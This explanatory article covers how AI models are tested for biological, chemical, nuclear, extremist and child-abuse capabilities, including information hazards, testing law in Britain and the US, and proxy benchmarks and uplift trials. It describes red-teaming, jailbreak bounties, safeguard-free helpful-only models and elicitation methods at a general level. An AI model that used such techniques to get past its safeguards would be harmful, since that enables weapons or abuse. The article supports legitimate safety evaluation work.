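# Testing AI models for biological weapons, extremism and other highly sensitive content: synthetic data, specialist testers and outside experts

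## What makes test content sensitive

Companies that build large AI models, government institutes and specialist firms test the models for dangerous abilities, usually before release. They check, for example, whether a chatbot would guide a novice towards a biological weapon, write propaganda for a terrorist group or produce sexual images of children. To find out, testers ask the model and judge its replies. The questions, replies and judges' notes can themselves be dangerous or unlawful, and some are sickening to look at. Testers therefore need safeguards for handling this material, and some of those safeguards make the tests less realistic.

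### Evaluations and red teams

An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can or will do, such as a fixed set of questions, a trial with human participants, or a red-team exercise. A red team is a group of people, sometimes aided by software, who probe a model as a hostile or careless user might, to find what harm it can do. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper by Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, treats red teaming as one of several evaluation methods and contrasts it with benchmarks. A benchmark gives every model the same prompts (the inputs a user types) so their scores can be compared, whereas a red team writes prompts for one model and changes them as it finds weaknesses.

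The term "red teaming" came into AI from the military and cybersecurity. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, criticize its narrowing to finding flaws in individual models, while *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) finds the term so broad that it overlaps with benchmarking. *Reality Check* (2025) distinguishes between expert, public and automated red teaming, a division that is more useful for handling sensitive material. Members of the public are good at finding failures that experts would not think of, but it would be reckless to have them test models on weapons questions.

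Much of the most guarded testing concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and the knowledge needed to make them. Testers usually try to determine uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with an AI model than with a baseline such as internet search alone. A reply can look alarming but give no uplift if the same text is on the first page of search results.

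### The parts of a dangerous-capability test

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described one such test in its 2026 system card (a public document on a model's abilities and safeguards) for Claude Mythos 5.1. Specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and then scored them on two scales. The uplift scale ran from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts could offer), and the feasibility scale ran from 0 to 3. Software also gave the model fixed tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions that include images. Anthropic did much of this work with a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the safeguards that make the public version refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have made the model look less able than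 it is.

Some exercises produce whole plans that experts have spent hours improving. Amazon (2025), in the technical report on its Nova models, describes an exercise by the firm Nemesys Insights in which eight experts in two teams built and refined threat plans over a six-hour planning cycle. One scenario involved a non-state group acquiring highly enriched uranium and smuggling it across borders.

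Such a test may therefore contain prompts, model outputs, answer keys, experts' notes and a specially trained model, each of which can do harm in a different way. A good set of prompts shows an attacker what to ask, and a prompt that got past the safeguards in a test may get past them in public use. Outputs were a smaller worry when they were often poor, but test transcripts become more valuable to steal as models improve. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), which describes more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts, reported that models could sometimes produce detailed, expert-level knowledge, though not often in most areas. Three years later, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where human experts averaged 0.221. The biologists on the red team gave it a median uplift score of 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful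 time.

Answer keys and experts' notes may be more sensitive than the model's outputs. The reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 found quantities that were off by a factor of about ten and figures that proved to be guesses, and Anthropic observed that users who did not know how to challenge the model tended to carry its errors forward. An attacker who stole only the raw transcripts would inherit those mistakes, but could locate them with the experts' notes. The helpful-only model poses a different risk, because anyone with a copy can keep asking it new questions.

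*ABC-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark of biological abilities in AI agents (models that carry out tasks with the help of tools). Its first design principle is that such tests should measure capabilities that could let someone cause serious biological harm, "while minimizing information hazards". These aims conflict, because making a task more like real weapons work makes a good score more meaningful but also means the task itself reveals more about how to do that work.

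### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Because the definition includes potential spread, a file on a tester's server is a hazard before anyone leaks it. The definition covers only true information, so it excludes a wrong recipe, which may hurt the person who follows it but does not bring an attacker closer to a weapon. Much of what models write during testing is wrong in this way, which is one more reason why notes that correct it need care.

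Bostrom distinguishes six ways in which information can carry risk, and four of them bear on AI testing. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard can arise without such detail, because a capable team that hears of a general approach, or merely that something is possible, can work out the rest. An attention hazard can arise from facts already in print. Would-be attackers have a huge number of possible ways of doing harm to search through, and a defender who publicises the worst vulnerabilities shortens that search. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry consortium, applies this point to biological tests, whose published results may increase the risk that the testers set out to understand. Secrecy is not a complete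 solution, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer, as Bostrom warns, that the idea is valuable. An evocation hazard comes from the manner of presentation, because a vivid account of an event can trigger mental states that a dry one would not.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, approach the matter from the tester's side and list four kinds of potentially hazardous information:

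- Results. A published finding that a model can do something new and offensive may spur others to invest in it. The analogy they offer is the nuclear bomb in the 1940s, whose most valuable secret was supposedly that it was possible.
- Evaluation datasets. Other people could fine-tune a model on the test material (train it further) and so teach it the ability that the test measures.
- Elicitation techniques. Testers often need special wording or extra training to bring out what a model can do, and the same methods may work for a bad actor on a similar model.
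- Trained models. A model that researchers have made dangerous on purpose, in order to study it, is a hazard in itself. Where making it took original research, Shevlane and colleagues compare the work to gain-of-function research in virology, which gives pathogens new abilities.

This list can conflict with good scientific practice. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, has a template with an entry for any strategies the testers used to get round a model's safeguards. Readers need this information to judge how hard the testers tried, but Shevlane and colleagues want researchers to be cautious about sharing such techniques. There is also a reason to keep datasets secret that is unrelated to attackers. Questions published online may end up in the next model's training data, and its score then means little.

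### Four kinds of sensitivity

Shevlane and colleagues drew up that list with attackers in mind. They mention emotional distress to crowdworkers separately, as a harm that running a test can cause. When deciding how to handle a particular file, it helps to consider four properties separately, since each can occur without the others: the content may help an attacker, be illegal to make or hold, harm the people who view it, or be a state secret.

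These properties differ mainly in when the harm happens. Content that helps an attacker does no harm until an attacker gets it. With illegal content, the offence may be complete as soon as a tester makes or keeps the file, even if the tester never shares it. Distressing content harms people when they view it, and the tester is the first person harmed. A state regards its secret as compromised once anyone without authorisation learns it, even if that person isn't hostile.

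A laboratory protocol for growing a dangerous pathogen does not harm a microbiologist who reads it, but it could do harm if it spreads. It is a data hazard in Bostrom's sense and clearly belongs with content that helps an attacker. It may also raise legal problems, though more because of the work around it than because of the text itself. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international bodies, notes that researchers who study AI assistance in weapons development, or publish what they find, could inadvertently violate national security laws or treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention.

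An execution video made by a terrorist group offers little technical help, and one sentence could convey most of the facts in it. The harm comes from the images, which makes the video an evocation hazard and places it mainly among content that injures its viewers. It is also propaganda, so a tester who let copies circulate would help the group that made it. Possessing the video is also illegal where the law forbids possession of terrorist material.

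An image of child sexual abuse is sensitive first because it is illegal. Making or possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime in many countries, in some of them even when the material is computer-generated. Ofcom noted in 2024 that UK law made it an offence to possess, show, distribute or make such material, or to attempt to, so firms could not test for it directly without risking prosecution. Most red teaming counts a harmful output as a successful attack, but a successful attack that produced CSAM would itself be a crime. The image also harms people who see it. An attacker learns nothing technical from the image but might from the prompt that produced it, even if the prompt contains nothing illegal. A single test can therefore leave an image and a prompt that need quite different handling.

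Like the pathogen protocol, a classified weapon design would help an attacker, but few people would find it upsetting to look at. The main difference is that a state owns the design and decides who may know it, even where the details are dull or have already leaked. Holding it without authorisation is also generally a crime. This complicates testing. If a model describes a component of a warhead, a tester without a security clearance cannot check whether the description is right, and a tester with a clearance who says that it is right has confirmed a secret. Bengio and colleagues report that data relevant to chemical and biological risk is also often classified, particularly data on states' use of AI, and that the resulting gap in the evidence makes the size of the risk harder to judge.

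### Three precautions and their gaps

Testers have three main ways of limiting these harms. They can replace the real material with harmless or invented content. They can let only a few senior or specially trained staff see the real material. Or they can bring in outside experts, who work under rules about what data they may hold, copy and report.

| Precaution | Sensitivity it addresses | Sensitivity it leaves untouched |
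|---|---|---|
| Substitute the material | Help to attackers, distress and state secrets, as far as the testers' own inputs go | Illegality, where an artificial version is also a crime; any sensitivity in the model's replies |
| Restrict the people | Help to attackers; distress, in part; state secrets, if the staff hold clearances | Illegality |
| Bring in outside experts under data rules | Help to attackers; state secrets, if the experts hold clearances; illegality, only if their organisation may lawfully hold the material | Distress, which passes to the experts |

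Substitution looks the most complete of the three, but it controls only what the testers put in. A made-up prompt from a fictional extremist can still draw a real and usable answer from a capable model, so the outputs need protecting even when the inputs are harmless. Substitution can also weaken the evidence a test provides. Researchers who study biological and chemical risk often resort to benign proxy tasks, which need much the same skills as dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of synthesising pharmaceuticals and culturing low-risk bacteria. Researchers then have to infer how far success at those tasks predicts success with a weapon.

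Restricting who does the testing does not remove the legal limits, which apply to trained testers as they do to anyone else unless there is an exemption. It means fewer people see distressing material, but each of them sees more of it if the amount of work stays the same.

Outside experts already know much of the content. A virologist who marks a model's answers on virology probably learns little new that she could misuse. Some organisations also have a standing that an AI company lacks. Ofcom mentions national hotlines and reporting bodies that may need to process child abuse material in their ordinary work, under watertight security and legal oversight. The risk is that what the experts write down could leak, and each new partner adds another place where that can happen. Anthropic gave its biosecurity experts a purpose-built secure interface in 2023, and when it planned to turn their knowledge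 into automated tests, it concluded that the work required trusted third parties and strong information security.

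## Test content that is illegal to create, hold or share

How easily an honest tester can break the law depends on the material, and the law is strictest on child sexual abuse.

### Child abuse images

A red team that gets an image model to produce CSAM may itself have committed a crime, so it has to rely on whatever defences the law offers. In Britain, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make an indecent photograph of a child or a "pseudo-photograph", a computer-made image that looks like a photograph. People who need to make such an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime have a narrow defence, and someone who only possesses one can argue that they had a legitimate reason. Parliament did not write either defence with a software company's routine checks in mind. The Home Office concluded in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that companies were either legally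 blocked from testing for such material or faced significant legal risk in doing so. Developers therefore could not tell when a safeguard had failed or whether a repair had worked.

American federal law has no general exemption for testers either. It offers a defence to a person charged with possession who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. That defence might protect an engineer who comes across an image by accident, but it would be unlikely to protect a team that sends a model hundreds of prompts to find one that works.

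In August 2026, the federal appeals court in Chicago held that the First Amendment protects private possession at home of AI-generated sexually explicit images of children. Prosecutors had charged a Wisconsin defendant, Steven Anderegg, with producing, distributing and possessing such images, allegedly made with the image model Stable Diffusion. The trial court dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed. Writing for the appeals court in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Lee (2026) explained that the case fell between earlier Supreme Court decisions: a 1969 decision protects possession of obscene material at home, a 1990 decision lets governments ban home possession of images of actual children, and a 2002 decision rejected the government's arguments for banning virtual ones. According to Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images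 Would Not Survive*, which contrasts the ruling with British law, the protection applies only if the images depict no real person and never leave the house.

A company's test would meet few of those conditions. The test runs on business servers, staff share the results, and a model trained on photographs of real children may reproduce a recognisable face. The ruling also left the production and distribution charges in place, and a red team that gets past a model's safeguards has produced an image, whatever it does with the file.

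### The British testing defence

The British government decided to solve the problem through legislation. Its Crime and Policing Bill already contained a power to authorise tests of software that generates child abuse images, and on 12 November 2025 the government tabled a broader replacement. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained that the new version would also cover other child sexual abuse material, such as advice on grooming, as well as extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. The record of the Lords debate two weeks later, Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), includes a warning that testers "could be liable to prosecution if they create illegal images during testing".

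The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, becoming the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 111 contains the testing power. It allows the Secretary of State (in British law, any of the senior ministers with that title) to make regulations that can create a defence for authorised people to offences listed in section 112. The section doesn't protect a tester until both Houses of Parliament have approved the regulations in draft, the regulations have been made, and a minister has authorised that particular tester.

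"Technology testing activities" are activities carried out in the course of testing technology, or in connection with it, for either of two purposes. The first is to investigate whether somebody may have made or adapted the technology to create prohibited material, as an investigator would with a suspect model. The second is to test whether the technology could be used to create such material, as a developer would before release. The words "in connection with" are important because somebody also has to store, move, classify and eventually destroy the outputs, and a defence that covered only the prompting would leave the rest of the team unprotected.

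The Act does not restrict who may apply. A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, mentioned AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and works to have them removed. The Home Office said ministers might also authorise their own civil servants. Parliament does not vote on individual authorisations, because the Home Office regards them as essentially a contractual or regulatory matter.

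Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, change them, charge fees to recover their costs, and suspend or withdraw permission. The regulations may also make breaking a condition a crime, punishable only by a fine. The Home Office said in its memorandum that it wanted this penalty available for testers who substantially fail to keep to the safety conditions. The greater risk for a tester may be losing the defence, which would expose them to prosecution for the images. Whether a breach removes the defence will depend on how ministers draft the regulations.

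A single regime will cover the whole United Kingdom, although most of this criminal law is devolved. The British government must consult Scottish ministers before it makes regulations but doesn't need their agreement. The Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records that a committee asked why Scottish ministers had no equivalent power and no veto. The British government replied that separate powers could lead to different criteria and safeguards, creating legal uncertainty for testers, and that requiring consent could cause delay. The committee noted that the two legislatures could have coordinated separate regulations, as they do in many other fields.

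The defence could apply only to the offences listed in section 112. For England and Wales, these include making, sharing and possessing indecent photographs of children, possessing non-photographic prohibited images of them, and possessing a "paedophile manual". The list also includes extreme pornography and several offences concerning intimate images of adults, real or faked. It includes no terrorism offence. Ministers can add to the list by regulation, again with the approval of both Houses.

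The list also omits the new offence of making or supplying a "nudification" tool, software that creates fake intimate images of people. It came into force on 29 June 2026 and carries up to three years in prison. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police guidance on it. The offence does not cover possession, so a tester who only receives such a tool does not commit it, but the person who sends the tool might need one of its defences, such as acting to investigate crime.

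Another new offence does cover possession. Section 72 makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a child sexual abuse image-generator, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. In a factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government says that the offence targets people who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. A developer's red team could still come close to committing it, because testers sometimes fine-tune a model to see how easily an offender could remove its safeguards, and doing this with an image model might produce such a generator. In the same factsheet, the government envisages that the testing defence will allow authorised organisations to possess these models. Section 72 itself was not yet in force in August 2026.

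Sections 111 and 112 have been in force since 29 June 2026, but by early December ministers appear to have made no regulations under them and authorised no testers. A developer who wants to test for CSAM directly therefore has no more protection than in 2024, when Ofcom warned that firms risked prosecution. The factsheet reports that the Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, a rise of 26,385 per cent, which implies about 13 the year before.

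Some campaigners think permitting tests does not go far enough. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported their calls for further action when the government announced the plan. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* quotes Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC, who welcomed the change but wanted testing to be mandatory. The Act as it stands does not require companies to apply for permission, so they can avoid finding out what their models can do.

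### The American safe-harbour debate

The United States has no equivalent power. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, wants Congress to create a safe harbour, a legal promise not to punish good-faith testers who keep to set conditions. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) sets out the case for a safe harbour and the main objections to it.

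Pfefferkorn argues that society should want the big companies' models to be as safe as possible, because tens of millions of people use them every day. Companies can confirm that safety only by attacking the models as an offender would, but federal law puts them at legal risk if an attack works. Offenders don't observe such limits, so red teams work, in Pfefferkorn's words, "with one hand tied behind their backs".

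The argument also depends on indirect methods not being enough. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, suggests that a model able to depict both children and naked adults can combine the two. Some testers therefore examine those components separately, without asking for the illegal combination. Preliminary results described by Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, suggest that filtering one component out of the training data may not prevent a model from combining them. Her team automatically removed about 94 per cent of the training images for a concept such as "child", and the model could still produce a composed image, in this case a harmless one of a child wearing glasses. The experiment doesn't show that every filtered model can produce abuse images, but it does show that developers can't assume a model is safe because its training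 data was filtered, and that they need some way to test the finished model.

The final argument is that only federal legislation would be enough. Some states, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their own possession laws, but they cannot exempt anyone from federal law. The Justice Department could publish a "comfort letter" promising not to prosecute, much as it did in 2022 for good-faith security researchers under the main federal computer-crime statute. But a later administration could withdraw the letter, just as it could revoke an executive order. Private agreements between the department and individual companies would not scale. At the time of Mithani's article, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children was the only group with federal authorisation to handle CSAM.

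Thorn's experience supports the claim that legal doubt discourages useful work. David Rust-Smith, an engineer there, told Mithani that the organisation would do more red teaming and research on particular models if it knew which parts were legally risky. When Thorn's own detection models perform badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who may lawfully store and review the images. Large companies still do some testing. Anthropic said in-house experts red-team its models for child sexual exploitation, though it did not explain how.

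The most obvious objection to immunity is that an abuser could pose as a safety tester. Pfefferkorn would limit immunity to people whom a particular company employs or has under contract. That would make impostors easier to catch, but it would also exclude academics and charities who want to test a model without the developer's approval, and who may have the least reason to test it leniently.

A safe harbour would also result in more abuse images, some of which might resemble real children. Supporters can reply that offenders already make many such images, and that a handful made in a sealed system may prevent many more. This defence holds only if the statute requires testers to stop once they have shown that a model can produce such images, and to destroy or hand over any they have made. A rule that let a company collect successful outputs for later comparison would be much harder to defend.

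It is also uncertain how many companies would use the protection. Testing costs money, and a plaintiff's lawyer could later request the record of a bad result. The NSPCC sees the same weakness in the British scheme, and immunity from prosecution would not fix it. In Congress, Pfefferkorn has heard the opposite complaint, that making red teaming safer for companies merely helps "Big Tech" when it ought to be punished.

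No federal bill for a testing safe harbour appears to have been introduced, but Congress has considered two related bills. Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim have introduced one on screening AI training data for abuse material. The Senate has passed another to protect cloud companies that store such material for the police, and BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* shows it going to the House in May 2026. Neither bill would let a developer find out what a finished model can generate.

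### Terrorist material

The law gives testers more freedom with extremist content, though in Britain they may not find out how much until after they have done the testing. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or record information of a kind likely to be useful to a person committing or preparing an act of terrorism, or to possess a document containing such information or view one online. The maximum sentence is 15 years, and prosecutors do not have to prove a terrorist purpose. The courts have narrowed the offence to information that by its nature gives practical help, which includes bomb-making instructions but not normally a sermon or a recruitment video.

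If a chatbot explains how to build a device and the tester saves the transcript, the tester has made a record of that kind. Having a reasonable excuse is a defence. Since 2019 the statute has listed journalism, academic research and not knowing what the document contained as examples. The list is not exhaustive, so a company's tester can argue that safety work, though not listed, is also a reasonable excuse. Once the defendant has produced enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

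A tester may question a model about attack methods and keep what the evaluation requires, preferably under a plan written before testing starts. The tester's excuse for holding the material is weaker if copies are kept after the project ends or found on a private laptop. No official grants permission beforehand, and if a case came to trial, a jury would decide whether the excuse was reasonable.

Propaganda falls mainly under the Terrorism Act 2006, which makes it a crime to circulate terrorist publications while intending to encourage terrorism or being reckless about whether doing so encourages it. Testers therefore take much less legal risk by asking a model for a recruitment post and grading it internally than by putting the post on a real forum to see how people respond.

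American law is more permissive. A federal statute on instructions for explosives and weapons of mass destruction applies to people who teach or distribute them intending them to be used in a violent federal crime, or knowing that the recipient intends to use them that way. An honest tester has neither that intent nor that knowledge. If a company has offices in both countries, an employee in London may therefore need a legal excuse to open a transcript that a tester in California made lawfully.

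### Nuclear secrets

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 creates a category of secret called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. Information can fall into this category even if it did not come from the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

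During testing, a model that has never processed a classified file might work out a correct detail of a warhead from published physics. On a literal reading of the Atomic Energy Act, its answer would be Restricted Data. Courts have not settled whether the Constitution allows the government to apply this rule to information that private people work out for themselves. In 1979 the government obtained a temporary court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

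The Act's heaviest penalties are for people who communicate Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with reason to believe that this will result. The Espionage Act separately punishes people who wilfully keep national defence information they have no right to hold. A tester without a clearance can safely ask about reactor physics, the history of the bomb and other textbook topics. It is legally risky to press a model for weapon-design details, publish its answers or ask a friend with a clearance whether they are right. The tester can't easily find out where the boundary lies, because officials will not normally confirm whether a statement is classified. Anthropic has dealt with this by having the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, test its models in a secure environment.

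### Export controls

Export law can restrict what two people in the same office tell each other. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, sending controlled technology abroad counts as an export. So, generally, does revealing it inside the United States to a foreign national who is not a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. This is called a deemed export, and letting a colleague read a screen can qualify. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and controlled items include dangerous pathogens, toxins and some chemical equipment. A wilful breach of these regulations can bring up to 20 years in prison. A parallel set of rules covers technical data on military goods.

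Both sets of rules exclude published information, which covers much of what a chatbot produces. A tester may therefore usually share with any colleague an answer that restates a journal article. The answers that matter most to the evaluation contain correct, useful details that nobody has published. If those details concern a controlled item, the company may need a licence before a foreign virologist can mark the answer. AI companies recruit internationally and the relevant experts live in many countries, so a firm must check whether a licence is required before it appoints graders. Storing unclassified files abroad is easier, since the rules do not treat properly end-to-end encrypted data as an export if the company meets certain conditions, including limits on the countries where it keeps the data.

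### The weapons conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bind states, which implement them through national criminal law. The biological treaty bans developing, producing, acquiring or keeping biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes, with no exception for peaceful work. The chemical treaty similarly restricts toxic chemicals largely according to their purpose and quantity, but it adds strict limits on a short list of the most dangerous ones. It also forbids helping or encouraging anyone to do what it prohibits.

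Neither treaty makes it an offence merely to ask a model a question or grade the reply. But testers who want to know whether the model's instructions work may not make a nerve agent to check a recipe, or build a device to disperse a pathogen, even for defensive reasons. Experiments with dangerous agents for protective purposes can be lawful, but they require the same licences, registered premises and security checks as any laboratory, and few AI companies have these. Most researchers use harmless proxy tasks instead. The warning by Bengio and colleagues about inadvertent violations applies mainly to marginal cases, such as when a tester passes a corrected protocol to somebody who turns out to have hostile aims. Criminal liability would then depend largely on what the tester knew.

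### Company terms of service

Even when the law allows outside red teaming, AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid it by banning users from getting round safeguards or requesting help with weapons. The company can close a tester's account and, in principle, sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argued that fear of losing access or facing legal action discouraged independent research, and that companies' own access programmes were no substitute because the companies chose who took part.

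They asked companies to promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who followed accepted rules for disclosing flaws. They also asked companies to promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and to back this with either independent bodies that would vet applicants or a fair appeals process. Several companies already made similar promises to people looking for conventional security holes, but those promises did not clearly cover someone who got a model to write something dangerous. Later that year, US copyright officials declined to exempt AI safety research from the law against breaking digital locks, partly because they thought researchers' main difficulties came from the companies' terms and account rules.

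Since then companies have mostly given selected people permission to attack a named system for a limited time, which falls well short of the general protection that Longpre and colleagues wanted. In August 2024 Anthropic announced an invitation-only programme that offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many topics. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could get its ChatGPT agent past ten biological and chemical safety questions with a single jailbreak. Applicants had to be accepted and then sign a non-disclosure agreement. Even general protection would bind only the company that gave it, and no company can exempt a tester from criminal law.

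## Harmless stand-ins for biological and chemical tasks

Researchers cannot lawfully ask novices to make a nerve agent, so to measure how much a model would help, they usually give the novices a harmless task instead. Bengio and colleagues say the legal risk is greatest in real-world uplift studies.

### What counts as a proxy task

A benign proxy task requires much the same skills as a dangerous one, but even someone who completes it perfectly hasn't made anything dangerous or learned a recipe for doing so. Culturing low-risk bacteria is one example, because keeping a culture of any species alive and free of contamination takes practice.

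A diluted version of the real task keeps the dangerous goal but leaves out some of the work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Reflection AI, a maker of open-weight models (models that anyone can download), gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. The participants had no laboratory, and the experts who wrote the marking scheme left out several key steps so that the scheme would not be an information hazard. A good plan would still have been hazardous, so a test like this needs security precautions that a test with harmless bacteria does not.

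Questions about precursor knowledge cover facts that a weapon-maker would need early on, or facts closely related to the dangerous ones. A correct answer shows that the model has the fact, but not that a person could use it in a laboratory. Researchers often call these questions proxies too, and the best-known set is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark.

### Question sets

The 2024 Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. According to Reflection AI, domain experts wrote 408 four-option questions for the chemistry part, on topics from general chemistry to purification and analysis. The questions cover knowledge that is a prerequisite for weapons work, adjacent to it or a component of it. The designers excluded anything they thought too sensitive to publish, and at least two experts from different organisations checked the questions.

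The screening made it possible to publish the set, which made it easy to use. In November 2026 Reflection AI reported that open-weight models scored between 58.6% and 78.2% on the chemistry questions, where guessing would give 25%. What these scores mean for safety is hard to say, since choosing the right answer from four options is very different from making anything. Publication also let others train on the test, a risk that Shevlane and colleagues had warned of. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a model on the biology and chemistry questions when it deliberately made the model as capable as possible in biology, to see how dangerous it could become.

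Later sets ask for more practical judgement. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new biotechnology, offers several in which each question has between four and ten statements and the model must pick out every correct one and no others. Guessing is of little use here. Someone who marked each statement true or false at random would get a four-statement question right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question one time in 1,024. Another SecureBio set, World-Class Biology, asks for written answers about research scenarios. Reflection AI ran 13 open-weight models on the text questions in four of these sets:

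| Question set | Subject | Questions used | Expert reference | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting | 200 | 33% | 59.3% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology, without explicitly hazardous material | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory methods for pathogens of concern | 100 | 31% | 61% |
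| World-Class Biology | Research scenarios that need rare expertise | 96 | 14% | 47.9% |

The expert reference for the virology test, 21.1%, is the experts' actual score on the text questions, while the other three are marks that, according to SecureBio, exceed the typical expert's score. Even so, the models scored well above the references. On the pathogen test, the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3%, still well above the expert reference. The best five were within one percentage point of each other, so the test can no longer show which of them is most capable.

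With TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI tried to test more of what scientists learn by doing. Experts with doctorates wrote down laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that could not be found online. For each procedure, they wrote three questions in which someone had done a step wrongly and the model had to work out what had happened. OpenAI kept 52 of the more than 100 procedures. Twelve other experts, each with a doctorate and at least a year of laboratory work, answered one question per procedure to provide a human baseline, and OpenAI set its warning threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores. In 2025 its open-weight model, gpt-oss, did better on this set than competing open models, but Wallace and colleagues report that it still fell short of the experts at finding faults in procedures, even after extra training for the purpose.

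The answers were not online, so a model could not have memorised them. Using unpublished answers also kept the test small. With 52 questions, a score near 50% can move by about 14 points in either direction depending on which questions the experts happened to write.

### Trials with novices

Question sets test what a model knows, so finding out what people can do with it requires a trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a working laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone through 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers,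 and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The five tasks modelled how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence, but none involved a dangerous virus. They ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to growing cells. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

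The AI group did better at some parts. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After the main analysis proved uninformative, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

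The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is therefore not evidence that the models were safe. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers who find no significant difference run a separate test of whether the effect is small enough to ignore. This trial's interval extends to 2.62, so it would fail any strict version of that test.

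*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The task was to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. The paper's account of the second attempt is unreliable because it reports one more success in the internet group but gives that group's total as three instead of two.

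The pilot's more lasting contribution is a list of criteria for a good stand-in, in order of importance. The task should be safe even when a novice gets it wrong. It should be hard enough that hardly anyone succeeds without AI, which leaves room for AI to improve the results. It should resemble something a particular kind of attacker would do with the equipment they would have. Researchers should be able to split it into segments, so that a participant who fails one can still attempt the next. They should also be able to measure success without relying on an observer's opinion.

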